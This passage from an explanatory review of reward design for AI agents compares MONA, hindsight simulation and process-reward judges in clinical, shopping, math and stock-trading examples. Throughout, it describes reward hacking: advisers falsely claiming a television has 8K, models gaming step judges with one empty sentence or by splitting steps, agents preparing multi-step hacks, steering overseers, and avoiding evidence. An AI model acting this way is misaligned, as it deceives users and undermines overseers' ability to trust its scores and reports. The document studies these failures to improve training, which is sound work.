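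Jia and colleagues prove that advantages leave the best policy unchanged. This is reassuring when the total reward is accurate, but a problem when it isn't. If sending the form and giving A earns the highest total, it will remain the best policy after the developers convert the total into step scores.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly in order of safety.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
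|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well she could finish the task herself | Gives no credit for steps that only the agent could follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Gives no credit for plans she can't understand |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
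| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses her score | The agent may steer her into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| The overseer waits for the real result and uses the final reward | Is the same as ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. If an overseer would give B whatever the blood test showed, then under the first method she would see the test as a waste of 5 points, and the agent would never order it. Under the second method, she can also give credit for the agent's use of the result.

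To avoid rewarding the hack, an overseer must forecast whether the patient will recover, not what the record will show. Recovery is what a prospectivist cares about. Traders in the prediction market who bet on the recorded score would correctly forecast 100 for the form if they expected the program to give A. They would be using the evidence available beforehand, but their forecast would still reward the hack.

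### Whether an overseer's forecast can mislead

Even a human overseer can misjudge what an action will lead to. Filan raised an objection Richard Ngo had made in 2020, with the example of an AI that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because she expects it to sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda. By rewarding the paragraph, she has rewarded the first step of a long plan, although the algorithm looked only one step ahead.

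Lindner conceded that such a plan could be optimal under MONA, but doubted that training would find it, because an agent would usually have to be planning the deception already. Filan was less sure, and said the danger arises when the overseer foresees the high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score gives no credit for it, and one who also foresees the method will disapprove. Lindner thought it uncommon for an overseer to foresee only the score, but Filan gave a plausible example in which the agent delegates the work to a company or a computer program. The overseer can predict that the company will meet its target, but not how.

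MONA removes the incentive to prepare hacks that the overseer can't foresee, but it can't correct an overseer's forecast that leaves out the harm. The choice of overseer is therefore as important as the one-step rule.

### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't address single-step hacks. In the coding task, models occasionally wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect, provided developers keep the steps small enough to evaluate. A chatbot can also tell users what they want to hear in a single step, so MONA would not prevent that.

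MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have foreseen its value.

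Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example of move 37 was less damaging than it sounds. Lee considered the move at length instead of dismissing it, and commentators seemed to grasp its point once they saw it. Other surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people when they look about ten moves ahead. Lindner agreed that a team of experts might have approved of move 37 after debating it. He compared this to supervising research, where he often recognises good proposals that he would not have thought of. An agent trained on such approval could therefore become better than its overseer, though perhaps not as good as an agent trained on an accurate measure of results.

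Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an agent maximising approval will earn at least as much reward as an expert if the approval correctly measures how well the expert would do after each action. Perfect imitation would earn only as much as the expert. If the approval is based on an optimal policy, MONA also finds an optimal policy, but an overseer who could supply that approval would already know how to do the task perfectly.

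The loss of move 37 also complicates the comparison with prospectivism. AlphaGo had calculated that the move was good, so it may well have been the right move given the program's evidence. An overseer without that evidence would train the program to play something else. MONA's approval therefore follows the evidence-relative standard but uses the overseer's evidence instead of the agent's, as with the judge who hasn't seen the blood test. This also makes approval a safeguard, because an agent can't earn it by acting on a secret plan, whether the plan is brilliant or harmful.

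Which loss matters more depends on how far developers trust their measure of results. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. A strange plan that earns a high score in a clinic or a business may be brilliant, or it may exploit a fault in the score. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the possible harm was still limited. They recommended better monitoring first.

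### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

The camera experiment had an unrealistically good overseer, because the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that solved the task perfectly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced this overseer with one that had to learn from examples. Two simple models estimated the chances that an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking, and the approval was the difference between their estimates.

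| Training method | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data that the original team released. With the learned overseer, the agent never hacked, but it seldom did the task either. Heath warns that this may only reflect too little training, since the best learned-overseer run lasted 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so longer training could either make it better at the task or lead it to hack. Most of the results also come from single runs.

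The learned overseer also depended on examples that identified hacks. Such examples are easy to label on a small grid where the hack is already known, but MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer doesn't have to recognise a hack to avoid rewarding it.

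## How agents game the judge, and what hindsight corrects

An overseer who judges actions by foresight has to predict their results, and an agent can raise its score by making her predictions too optimistic. For example, she would approve of drug A if the prescribing program convinced her that the drug cures 99% of patients like John. MONA doesn't remove the agent's incentive to do this.

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's responses and the model learns to earn better ratings. People usually judge a response before they have experienced the consequences of acting on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for giving users unrealistic expectations. In their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the judge sees a simulated outcome before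 rating the response.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a user consults an AI and then acts on its advice. Let s stand for the relevant facts when the conversation ends, and z for the user's state of mind at that point. Let EU(s, z) be the expected value of everything that happens to her from then until some time limit, if the facts are s and she acts as someone in that state of mind would. In slightly simplified notation, Liang and colleagues define two ways of valuing the conversation:

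foresight value = the sum, over every possible s, of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = the sum, over every possible s, of P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the user gives s. P(s | w) is the probability given by a world model, a program that predicts how events will unfold, and w is its information. The AI's advice can change z and therefore b, so it can raise the foresight value without improving anything. Advice also affects the hindsight value, because it influences what the user does, but it can't change P(s | w) as long as the developers leave the conversation out of w.

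Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the feature a customer needs. It is worth 1 to her if it has the feature and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If an adviser assures her that it has the feature, and she becomes 95% sure and buys it, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. If the adviser instead admits to not knowing, she buys nothing and both values are 0. The false assurance therefore scores higher than honesty on foresight value but lower on hindsight value.

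The foresight value is closest to the belief-relative standard of right action, applied to the user's beliefs, including any false ones that came from the AI. The hindsight value weighs possible results by their probabilities, as prospectivism does, but it relies on the world model's evidence. The developers sample many possible results from the world model and average them to approximate the expected result. The hindsight value therefore doesn't depend on what actually happened to anyone, despite its name, and real people are spared bad advice during training.

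The world model may be wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that the AI has no incentive to distort the model's predictions, because its advice can't affect them. But the AI could still learn to exploit existing errors. If the world model overrates one brand of television, the AI will score well by recommending that brand.

The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues derive a bound on how wrong a comparison between two policies can be if the simulation stops early. When each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and rewards at any step can differ by at most 1 point, the bound is 3.1 points for a simulation of 10 steps and 0.05 points for one of 50.

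### A shopping adviser

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on chatbots that advise shoppers. Each customer chose among three products and needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot had a table listing each product's price and eight features, with some features marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the table and had to ask.

The researchers scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

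The advisers were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It chatted with two advisers, chose what to buy from each, and picked the one whose service was more satisfactory. In the hindsight version, the researchers showed it whether the product it had bought met its requirement before it compared the advisers. They collected 10,000 such comparisons and trained the advisers on them either with PPO, which meant fitting a reward model to the comparisons and training the adviser to score well on it, or with DPO, which uses the comparisons directly. To check the simulated customer's choices, they asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preference matched the model's every time.

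When Llama-2-7B was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, its simulated customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight feedback instead, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. The utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B itself, rather than a larger model, simulated the results.

In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The table listed two televisions with 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third at $1,010 with no resolution specified. The adviser trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer bought it. The adviser trained with hindsight recommended the one at $1,438.

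The researchers then recruited 200 people, each of whom shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate.

| Adviser's training | Immediate rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret rate |
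|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the worse adviser. Among that adviser's customers, the immediate rating did not correlate significantly with how good the purchase was.

Hindsight training on shopping alone also raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on a test of how often models invent facts, from 0.44 to 0.50. After training with immediate feedback, it was 0.43.

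### What the simulated result leaves out

The hindsight-trained adviser still misled some customers. One wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the table listed two, at $770 and $950. The adviser said only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. That purchase has a utility of 0.81, but a judge who learns only that the racks are adjustable has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that revealing results for the chosen product alone may still encourage an adviser to conceal information about the others. When they revealed the full information, ratings aligned with utility.

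Another weakness would appear where results depend more on chance. The judge in these experiments said which of two advisers was better, but not by how much. Suppose A cures 60% of patients like John and kills the rest, giving it an average value of −340, compared with 80 for B. A judge who compares one simulated patient given A with one given B, and always chooses the better result, will prefer A 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices will rank A above B. Hindsight then acts as a best-act reward, even though every simulated result is realistic.

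Liang and colleagues' theory partly allows for this by assuming that a judge chooses more consistently when the difference is larger. In this example, B would come out ahead only if the judge preferred a complete cure to partial relief in fewer than about 83% of comparisons, and so low a rate seems unlikely. It would be better for the judge to rate each result in proportion to its value, or to compare large batches of results.

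### Hindsight or better foresight

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, disagree with this use of hindsight. They regard RLHS as a treatment for sycophancy, the single-step hack of telling users what they want to hear. They warn that hindsight can encourage multi-step hacks, and cite their loan experiment, in which hacking returned once approval came from simulated decisions. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks by improving oversight.

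In the clinic example, the program could send patients a form instead of having a nurse phone, give them A, and get credit for curing those who died. If a world model simulates the patients, a hindsight judge will see the deaths and reject this plan. If the model instead learned to predict results from the clinic's records, it will predict that patients who receive a form and A recover, and the judge will approve. False claims that A is safe could persuade MONA's overseer, but they would not affect a world model that doesn't take them as input.

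| How the agent gets an undeserved score | MONA | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the judge false hopes | Not prevented | Prevented, if the simulation reveals the harm |
| Takes a harmless-looking step that makes a later hack possible | Incentive removed, if the overseer doesn't favour the step | Not prevented, if the simulation contains the same measurement error |

The two methods address different failures, but developers can't fully combine them, because MONA depends on the overseer's own forecast, which simulated results would replace. The argument for hindsight is strong for a shopping adviser, whose work ends when the customer decides and whose results are easy to check. It is weaker for an agent that runs a business over many months, where a high simulated profit might come from unnoticed fraud.

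Developers may also be able to correct false hopes without simulating anything. In the shopping experiments, the hindsight judge learned whether the product was suitable, which the ordinary judge didn't know. An overseer with the adviser's table could have rejected the claim about 8K resolution before the sale. Farquhar and colleagues favour this sort of oversight, though it works only for claims that somebody can check in advance.

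Another option is to penalise agreement directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to people's preferences, so even a reward model that captured those preferences perfectly could encourage it. Developers can reduce sycophancy fairly easily if they can reliably detect agreement, but it is less clear whether they can do so without losing the other benefits of training on preferences. The penalty might also miss the false claim about the television, because the customer hadn't expressed an opinion for the adviser to agree with.

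### Learned judges of reasoning

When a trained model judges an agent's reasoning steps, the agent can learn what kind of text the judge scores highly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on difficult competition problems, with a step judge's score as the only reward. They did this separately with two judges.

One judge, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. During training, the model's reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but it never got more than 3–4% of the answers right. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain.

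The other judge, from the Qwen family, checks for mistakes, and the reward was the lowest score it gave any step of a solution. Within 100 training steps, the model was earning the maximum reward of 1.0 and getting no answers right. It had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so the judge gave it full marks. A prescribing program trained with such a judge could write that it will consider John's options carefully and then never give him a drug, which would leave him permanently incurable.

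The problems were so hard for this model that it had little chance of earning a high score without gaming the judge. But *VeriGate* reports a similar failure on school-level mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 31% of the problems right after training on a step judge's scores alone, compared with 71% after training on final answers. A 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way, at 92.0% and 92.3%. A second judge can help reveal this kind of gaming. Solutions from a model trained on one judge's scores averaged 0.51 with that judge and 0.03 with an independent one. Solutions from *VeriGate*'s own method, which also uses final answers, averaged 0.20 with the first judge and 0.14 with the second.

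How developers turn the judgments into a reward matters too. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that without strict rules on format, a model would append an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the judge would grade that one instead. When part of the reward was the share of steps that were correct, the model split simple operations into many steps. A solution with three correct steps and one incorrect step is 75% correct, but splitting the correct steps into 30 raises that to 97%. When the formula instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step.

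Developers can block such tricks once they notice them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned process rewards for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, it began repeating the same critique, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repetition first.

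With good safeguards, a step judge can do better than an outcome-based reward. Rahman and colleagues imposed format rules and used a judge that explained its assessment of each step before giving one verdict on the whole solution. A model trained on those verdicts averaged 47.4% on six sets of math problems, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for correct final answers.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges trained on assessments made with the right answer in view were slightly worse at finding the first wrong step than judges trained on a majority vote of 16 assessments made without it (66.4 compared with 67.5 on a 100-point scale). They explain that seeing the answer led the assessor to accept faulty steps when the result was right and reject sound steps when the result was wrong. Hindsight can therefore protect a judge from false promises and still make it worse at judging reasoning.

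### Staying ignorant

A judge who considers only the evidence an agent had can also encourage the agent to avoid evidence. None of these experiments tested for this, but a hypothetical case shows how it could happen. Suppose drug A cures 99% of patients with John's record and kills the rest, while drug C does the reverse. A note in each patient's file records which drug is the cure, and reading it takes time worth 1 point. The judge sees only what the program has read, and awards 100 points if the program gives the drug with the best prospects on that evidence.

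| What the program does | Average score | Average value | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A without reading the note | 100 | 89 | 1 |
| Reads the note and gives the cure | 99 | 99 | 0 |

Without the note, A has the best prospects, since it is worth 89 and B is worth 80. Every approval is therefore correct on the program's evidence, but the program learns never to open the file. The incentive to leave the file closed would be stronger if the program were also rewarded for prescribing A, because reading the note would sometimes require it to prescribe C instead.

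This resembles the pharmacy example, where the program threw out the better drugs so that its choice would be the best one left. The judge could instead score the expected value of each decision, which is 89 without the note and 99 with it. But she would need to know how often unread notes contain bad news. If she assumed that A cures more than about 99.91% of patients whose files nobody has opened, she would value giving A without reading the file at more than 99, and the program would again leave the files closed.

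A prospectivist can reply that evidence the agent should have gathered also counts. On Zimmerman's earlier view, it is wrong to give A to a patient whose file names C, even if nobody has opened the file. On his revised view, which counts only evidence the agent has used, giving A may be right. But the agent also chose to leave the file closed, and that choice had worse prospects than reading the note.

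Developers could build either version of the reply into the reward. Under the first, a judge who has read the file subtracts 1,100 points when the program gives A to the one patient in 100 whom it will kill. Under the second, she subtracts 11 points whenever the program prescribes without reading the note. Both reduce the average score for prescribing without reading the note from 100 to 89, its actual value. As with skipped brake checks, the program would learn sooner from the smaller, more frequent penalty. To set that penalty, the judge has to know that the notes exist and how often they change the best choice, but she doesn't need to know the contents of any particular note.

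This penalty doesn't require the program to gather all the evidence it can. If reading a note took time worth 20 points, reading it would score 80 and not reading it would score 89, so the program would reasonably leave it unread.

Simulated hindsight could also correct this kind of ignorance, because one in every 100 patients given A without a check of the file would die in the simulation. But a judge who compared single pairs of results would prefer the unchecked result 99% of the time, since skipping the check saves a point whenever A cures the patient. She would need to rate the results by their value, or compare them in large batches, for the program to learn to read the file.

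## Combining both rewards where results are noisy

A good investment decision often loses money. Suppose an investor's picks beat the market by an average of 0.5 percentage points over ten days, but luck makes individual results vary around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 46% of her picks will do worse than the market. She would need about 400 independent picks for her average gain to be twice its standard error, the amount luck typically moves an average.

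A year of market history contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, so Tomasik's problem of too few trials applies to a reward based on returns alone. A process score might help by giving less credit for gains from picks that the evidence didn't support. Stock selection is therefore a good test of a reward that combines returns with a process score.

### How Trade-R1 scores a decision

In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to pick stocks from daily briefings of news, prices and expert comment. Each briefing came with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. The model wrote out its reasoning and then named its stocks. They trained it on Chinese briefings from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested it on July to October 2025 in both China and the United States, a market it had not trained on.

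The outcome reward, r, was the return on the chosen stocks over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A second language model assigned the process score, s, from 0 to 1, by averaging three checks: whether the evidence supported the reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the decision fitted the evidence. The first check kept the model from earning full credit for acting on invented facts.

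In one printed example of the reasoning the judge has to catch, the prompt asks for distressed companies with new managers. The model's reasoning includes several statements that the briefing mentions no new managers, but it keeps treating good earnings as a sign that there might be some.

The briefings were too long for the judge to read reliably, so a search step first collected the passages about the chosen stocks. When the judge read the whole text instead, the trained model's return in China was 26.45%, compared with 37.76% with the search step. The model returned 32.60% before any training, so training on a poor process score can evidently make a model worse.

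However, because the search step retrieves only passages about the chosen stocks, the judge can tell whether the evidence supports buying them but not whether another stock had better prospects. A well-supported case for a mediocre stock can score 1. The process score therefore differs from a prospectivist's verdict, which would compare the expected returns of all the options.

### Adding and scaling

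Sun and colleagues tried two main ways of combining the scores. The first adds them:

r + 2s

The second scales the return by the quality of the reasoning:

r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

Suppose we measure r in percentage points and compare four trades.

| Trade | r | s | Added reward | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky gain after poor reasoning | +5 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
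| Gain after sound reasoning | +5 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Unlucky loss after sound reasoning | −5 | 0.9 | −3.2 | −5.5 |
| Loss after poor reasoning | −5 | 0.1 | −4.8 | −9.5 |

On returns alone, the lucky, reckless trade beats the unlucky, careful one by 10 points. Adding the process score narrows the gap to 8.4 and scaling narrows it to 8.5, so the reckless trade still scores far higher under both formulas. The scaled formula penalises the careful trade slightly more than returns alone would, because 2 − s is never less than 1. *AdaGuard* (2026) has a similar rule for models that check text against a safety policy, in which bad reasoning increases the penalty for a wrong verdict but good reasoning never reduces it. That rule is sensible when a wrong verdict is nearly always a mistake, but many market losses are not mistakes.

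The model's learning depends on the average rewards. If a trade is equally likely to gain or lose 5 points, the added reward averages 1.8 with sound reasoning and 0.2 with poor reasoning. The scaled reward averages 0.75 with sound reasoning and −3.25 with poor reasoning. Both formulas therefore favour sound reasoning, and on these numbers scaling does so more strongly.

Scaling also changes the incentive to take risks. Gains and losses count equally only when s is 0.75. Losses count four times as much as gains when s is 0, and gains count one and a half times as much as losses when s is 1. A trade that is equally likely to gain 5 points or lose 6 loses half a point on average, but with a perfect process score its average reward is ½ × 7.5 − ½ × 6 = 0.75. A model that has learned to satisfy the judge on every trade would therefore have a reason to make such trades. The added formula doesn't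 have this effect, because 2s is the same whether the trade wins or loses.

Sun and colleagues defend the scaled formula by arguing that it reduces noise. A gain with a process score of 0 counts half as much, which cuts its variance by three quarters. But a loss with the same process score counts double, which quadruples its variance, so the argument works only for gains.

### Why simple multiplication failed

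The researchers also tried the most obvious combination, r × s, which gave the model an incentive to reason badly. A loss of 5 points scores −4.5 if s is 0.9 and −0.5 if s is 0.1. Although the result isn't known in advance, the average reward is s times the expected return, so worse reasoning scores higher on average whenever the evidence points to a loss.

The model's process score averaged 0.711 on profitable decisions and 0.578 on losing ones. Some of that gap may have arisen because poor reasoning led to poor picks. But under the scaled formula, the score on losing decisions was 0.966. Better reasoning always helps under that formula, because it increases the reward for a gain and reduces the penalty for a loss.

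Multiplication also only weakly rewards good reasoning when the expected return is positive but small. Suppose a trade is equally likely to gain 6 points or lose 5. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the average of r × s, but 5.5 to the average scaled reward. This may be why the multiplied reward led to a process score of only 0.711 even on profitable decisions, while the untrained model averaged 0.897 overall.

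In medicine, the same formula could remove a program's incentive to choose the best drug for its patients. Suppose every treatment for a disease has a bad result, worth −20 with the best drug and −500 with the worst. A program that writes nonsense gets a process score of 0, and so a reward of 0, whichever drug it gives.

### The results in two markets

Sun and colleagues trained each version five times. The table gives the averages, and the "largest fall" is the biggest drop from a previous peak.

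| Version | Return, China | Process score, China | Largest fall, China | Return, US | Process score, US | Largest fall, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.60% | 0.897 | 9.84% | 16.90% | 0.774 | 5.06% |
| Returns only | 37.62% | 0.437 | 10.86% | 12.63% | 0.659 | 5.61% |
| Added reward | 39.38% | 0.956 | 11.97% | 11.40% | 0.758 | 5.88% |
| Scaled reward | 37.76% | 0.974 | 12.04% | 15.34% | 0.777 | 5.40% |
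| Market index | 17.91% | – | 4.15% | 10.43% | – | 2.98% |

They conclude that the scaled reward gives the best balance between returns and reasoning, and that it carries over better to a new market. The evidence is much stronger for reasoning than for profit, and the evidence on risk is slightly against the scaled reward.

Training on returns alone damaged the model's reasoning. Its process score in China fell by half, and its hallucination rate rose from 0.02 to 0.23. Sun and colleagues think the model memorised stocks that had done well in the training year and then invented reasons for buying them. That is plausible, but the fall in the score doesn't prove it. However the model picks its stocks, a reward that ignores reasoning gives it no incentive to reason accurately.

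Both combined rewards prevented this damage. But a score of 0.974 is weak evidence that the model's reasoning improved, because the model was trained to raise that score. In the US its score was 0.777, almost identical to the untrained model's. An independent judge would be a better test, as *VeriGate*'s comparison of two judges showed for mathematics. Sun and colleagues also stopped training at a preset point, and they acknowledge that a longer run might have taught the model to fool the judge.

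In China, the scaled reward and the returns-only reward produced almost the same return. In the US, the scaled reward's return was 2.7 points higher, but its five runs had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 1.2 for returns only. The difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The untrained model earned more in the US than any trained version, so at best the scaled reward limited the harm done by training. The added reward had the lowest US return, despite a process score close to the scaled version's.

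These spreads understate the uncertainty, because all five runs used the same four months of prices, or about eight separate ten-day periods. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) recommends at least three years of data for testing daily trading. According to *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, the reported advantage of one group of strategies largely disappeared when researchers tested them over two decades and more than 100 stocks and funds. In *Trade-R1*, Sun and colleagues avoided a common fault that the audit describes by choosing a test period after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have memorized those prices.

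Other evidence suggests that changes in reasoning need not change profits. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank the same 100 US stocks throughout 2024, varying how much the models reasoned before each answer. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest. In nine comparisons, more reasoning never produced a reliable gain after trading costs. However, the uncertainty was large enough to hide a modest benefit, and the experiment varied the amount of reasoning, which isn't the same as its quality.

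The process reward did not make the model safer. In China, the largest fall was 1.2 points worse with the scaled reward than with returns only, while runs of the same version differed by only about a tenth of a point. In the US, the two versions were too close to tell apart. The index also had a better Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) than every trained version in both markets, at 3.31 against at most 3.07 in China and 2.42 against at most 1.95 in the US. The trained models beat the index on returns, but they took more risk to do it.

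The scaled formula's preference for gambles doesn't seem to explain the larger fall in China, because the added formula has no such preference and did almost as badly. GRPO, which made forecasters overconfident by dividing by the spread of rewards, may have contributed, but the returns-only version used it too. A simpler explanation for the lack of improvement is that none of the judge's three checks covers how much the investor could lose, so a well-argued purchase of a very volatile stock can pass them all.

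### Letting one score block the other

Other developers give credit for good reasoning only when the result is a success. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for programming. Code that passes every test earns 1 point plus a reasoning score between 0 and 1, while code that fails earns neither. A model trained this way averaged 58.5% on a range of programming tests, compared with 54.9% for one trained without the reasoning score.

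When Fan and colleagues simply added the reasoning score to the test result, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while the model's programming stopped improving. The model could earn points for persuasive reasoning even when its code was broken. Adding the rewards in *Trade-R1* didn't fail as visibly, though the high process score in China brought no benefit in the US.

*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a score for the answer by a score for the search, for agents that answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A judge scores the search by comparing it with a record of how a person searched the same image. Multiplication is safe here because the answer's score is never negative, so a worse search can't reduce a penalty.

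On the hardest test, training on answers alone raised a small model's accuracy from 6.6% to 8.5%, but the quality of the searches behind its right answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6 out of 100. With the combined reward, accuracy was 20.8% and search quality was 75.3. Much of the benefit came from the human records. Average accuracy over six tests was 44.3% with them, 36.4% when the judge worked without them, and 34.0% with no judge. As in *Trade-R1*, the value of the process reward depended heavily on the information available to the judge.

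A gate of this kind works best when failure usually means that the agent did something wrong. In the drug case, if only a complete cure counts as success, the program would gamble with John's life as it did under a best-act reward, even if the judge rated its reasoning poorly. An investor's good picks would likewise earn no reward in the 46% of cases where they underperformed the market.

*Janus-Q* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses such a gate for stock trading. Its model reads a news story, identifies the type of event, and predicts whether the stock will rise or fall relative to what the market would lead one to expect. If the stock moves the opposite way, the model gets a fixed penalty and no credit for its reasoning. If the model predicts the direction correctly but misidentifies the type of event, it gets only part of the credit for profit. The second rule reduces the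 reward for a lucky profit, but under the first, a well-reasoned prediction that turns out wrong gets the same penalty as a careless one.

The fixed penalty also limits how much a large loss can lower the reward. Suppose a stock gains 1% nine times in ten and loses 20% the rest of the time, for an average loss of 1.1%. If the penalty for a wrong direction is one and a half times the reward for a right one, always predicting a rise still has a positive average direction score (0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75). The gate excludes the 20% loss from the profit score, so the model would learn to buy the stock even though it loses money on average.

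*Janus-Q* predicted the direction correctly 58.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% for its best rival. Most of that lead came from an earlier stage in which the model learned from labelled examples, since it was still right 54.6% of the time without the reward stage. *Janus-Q*'s largest fall was 12.0%, compared with 9.4% for the CSI 300, but the test lasted less than three months, which is too short to show whether the limit on losses made it reckless.

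*VeriGate* reverses the gate, using step scores only when every attempt at a problem has failed and results otherwise. When the researchers removed the gate and trained on step scores throughout, a small model's accuracy on school-level mathematics fell from 72.1% to 67.7%. The same rule would help little with stock selection, because different portfolios almost never earn exactly the same return. Training would nearly always use the results, even when they differed only by luck.

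### Giving every attempt the same luck

Developers can also remove some of the luck from a comparison without having anyone judge the reasoning. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) gives an example with eight correct attempts at a task, one of which the grader marks wrong by mistake. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35, although all eight were equally good. If all eight attempts share the same grading luck, the grader either accepts them all or rejects them all, and the model learns nothing from the error.

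Sakib tested this on an agent that used office software with random faults. When all attempts at a task faced the same faults during training, the agent's completion rate in the final test was 5.1 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. But the method missed the target Sakib had set in advance for faster learning. A mathematical example in the paper also shows that using the same randomness across attempts can make training noisier.

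*Trade-R1* already has some of this benefit, because its eight attempts at each briefing are judged on the same market over the same ten days. A general rise or fall in prices cancels out when the algorithm compares the attempts. Luck with individual stocks remains, so an attempt that picked a lucky stock will still look better than one that picked a good but unlucky stock.
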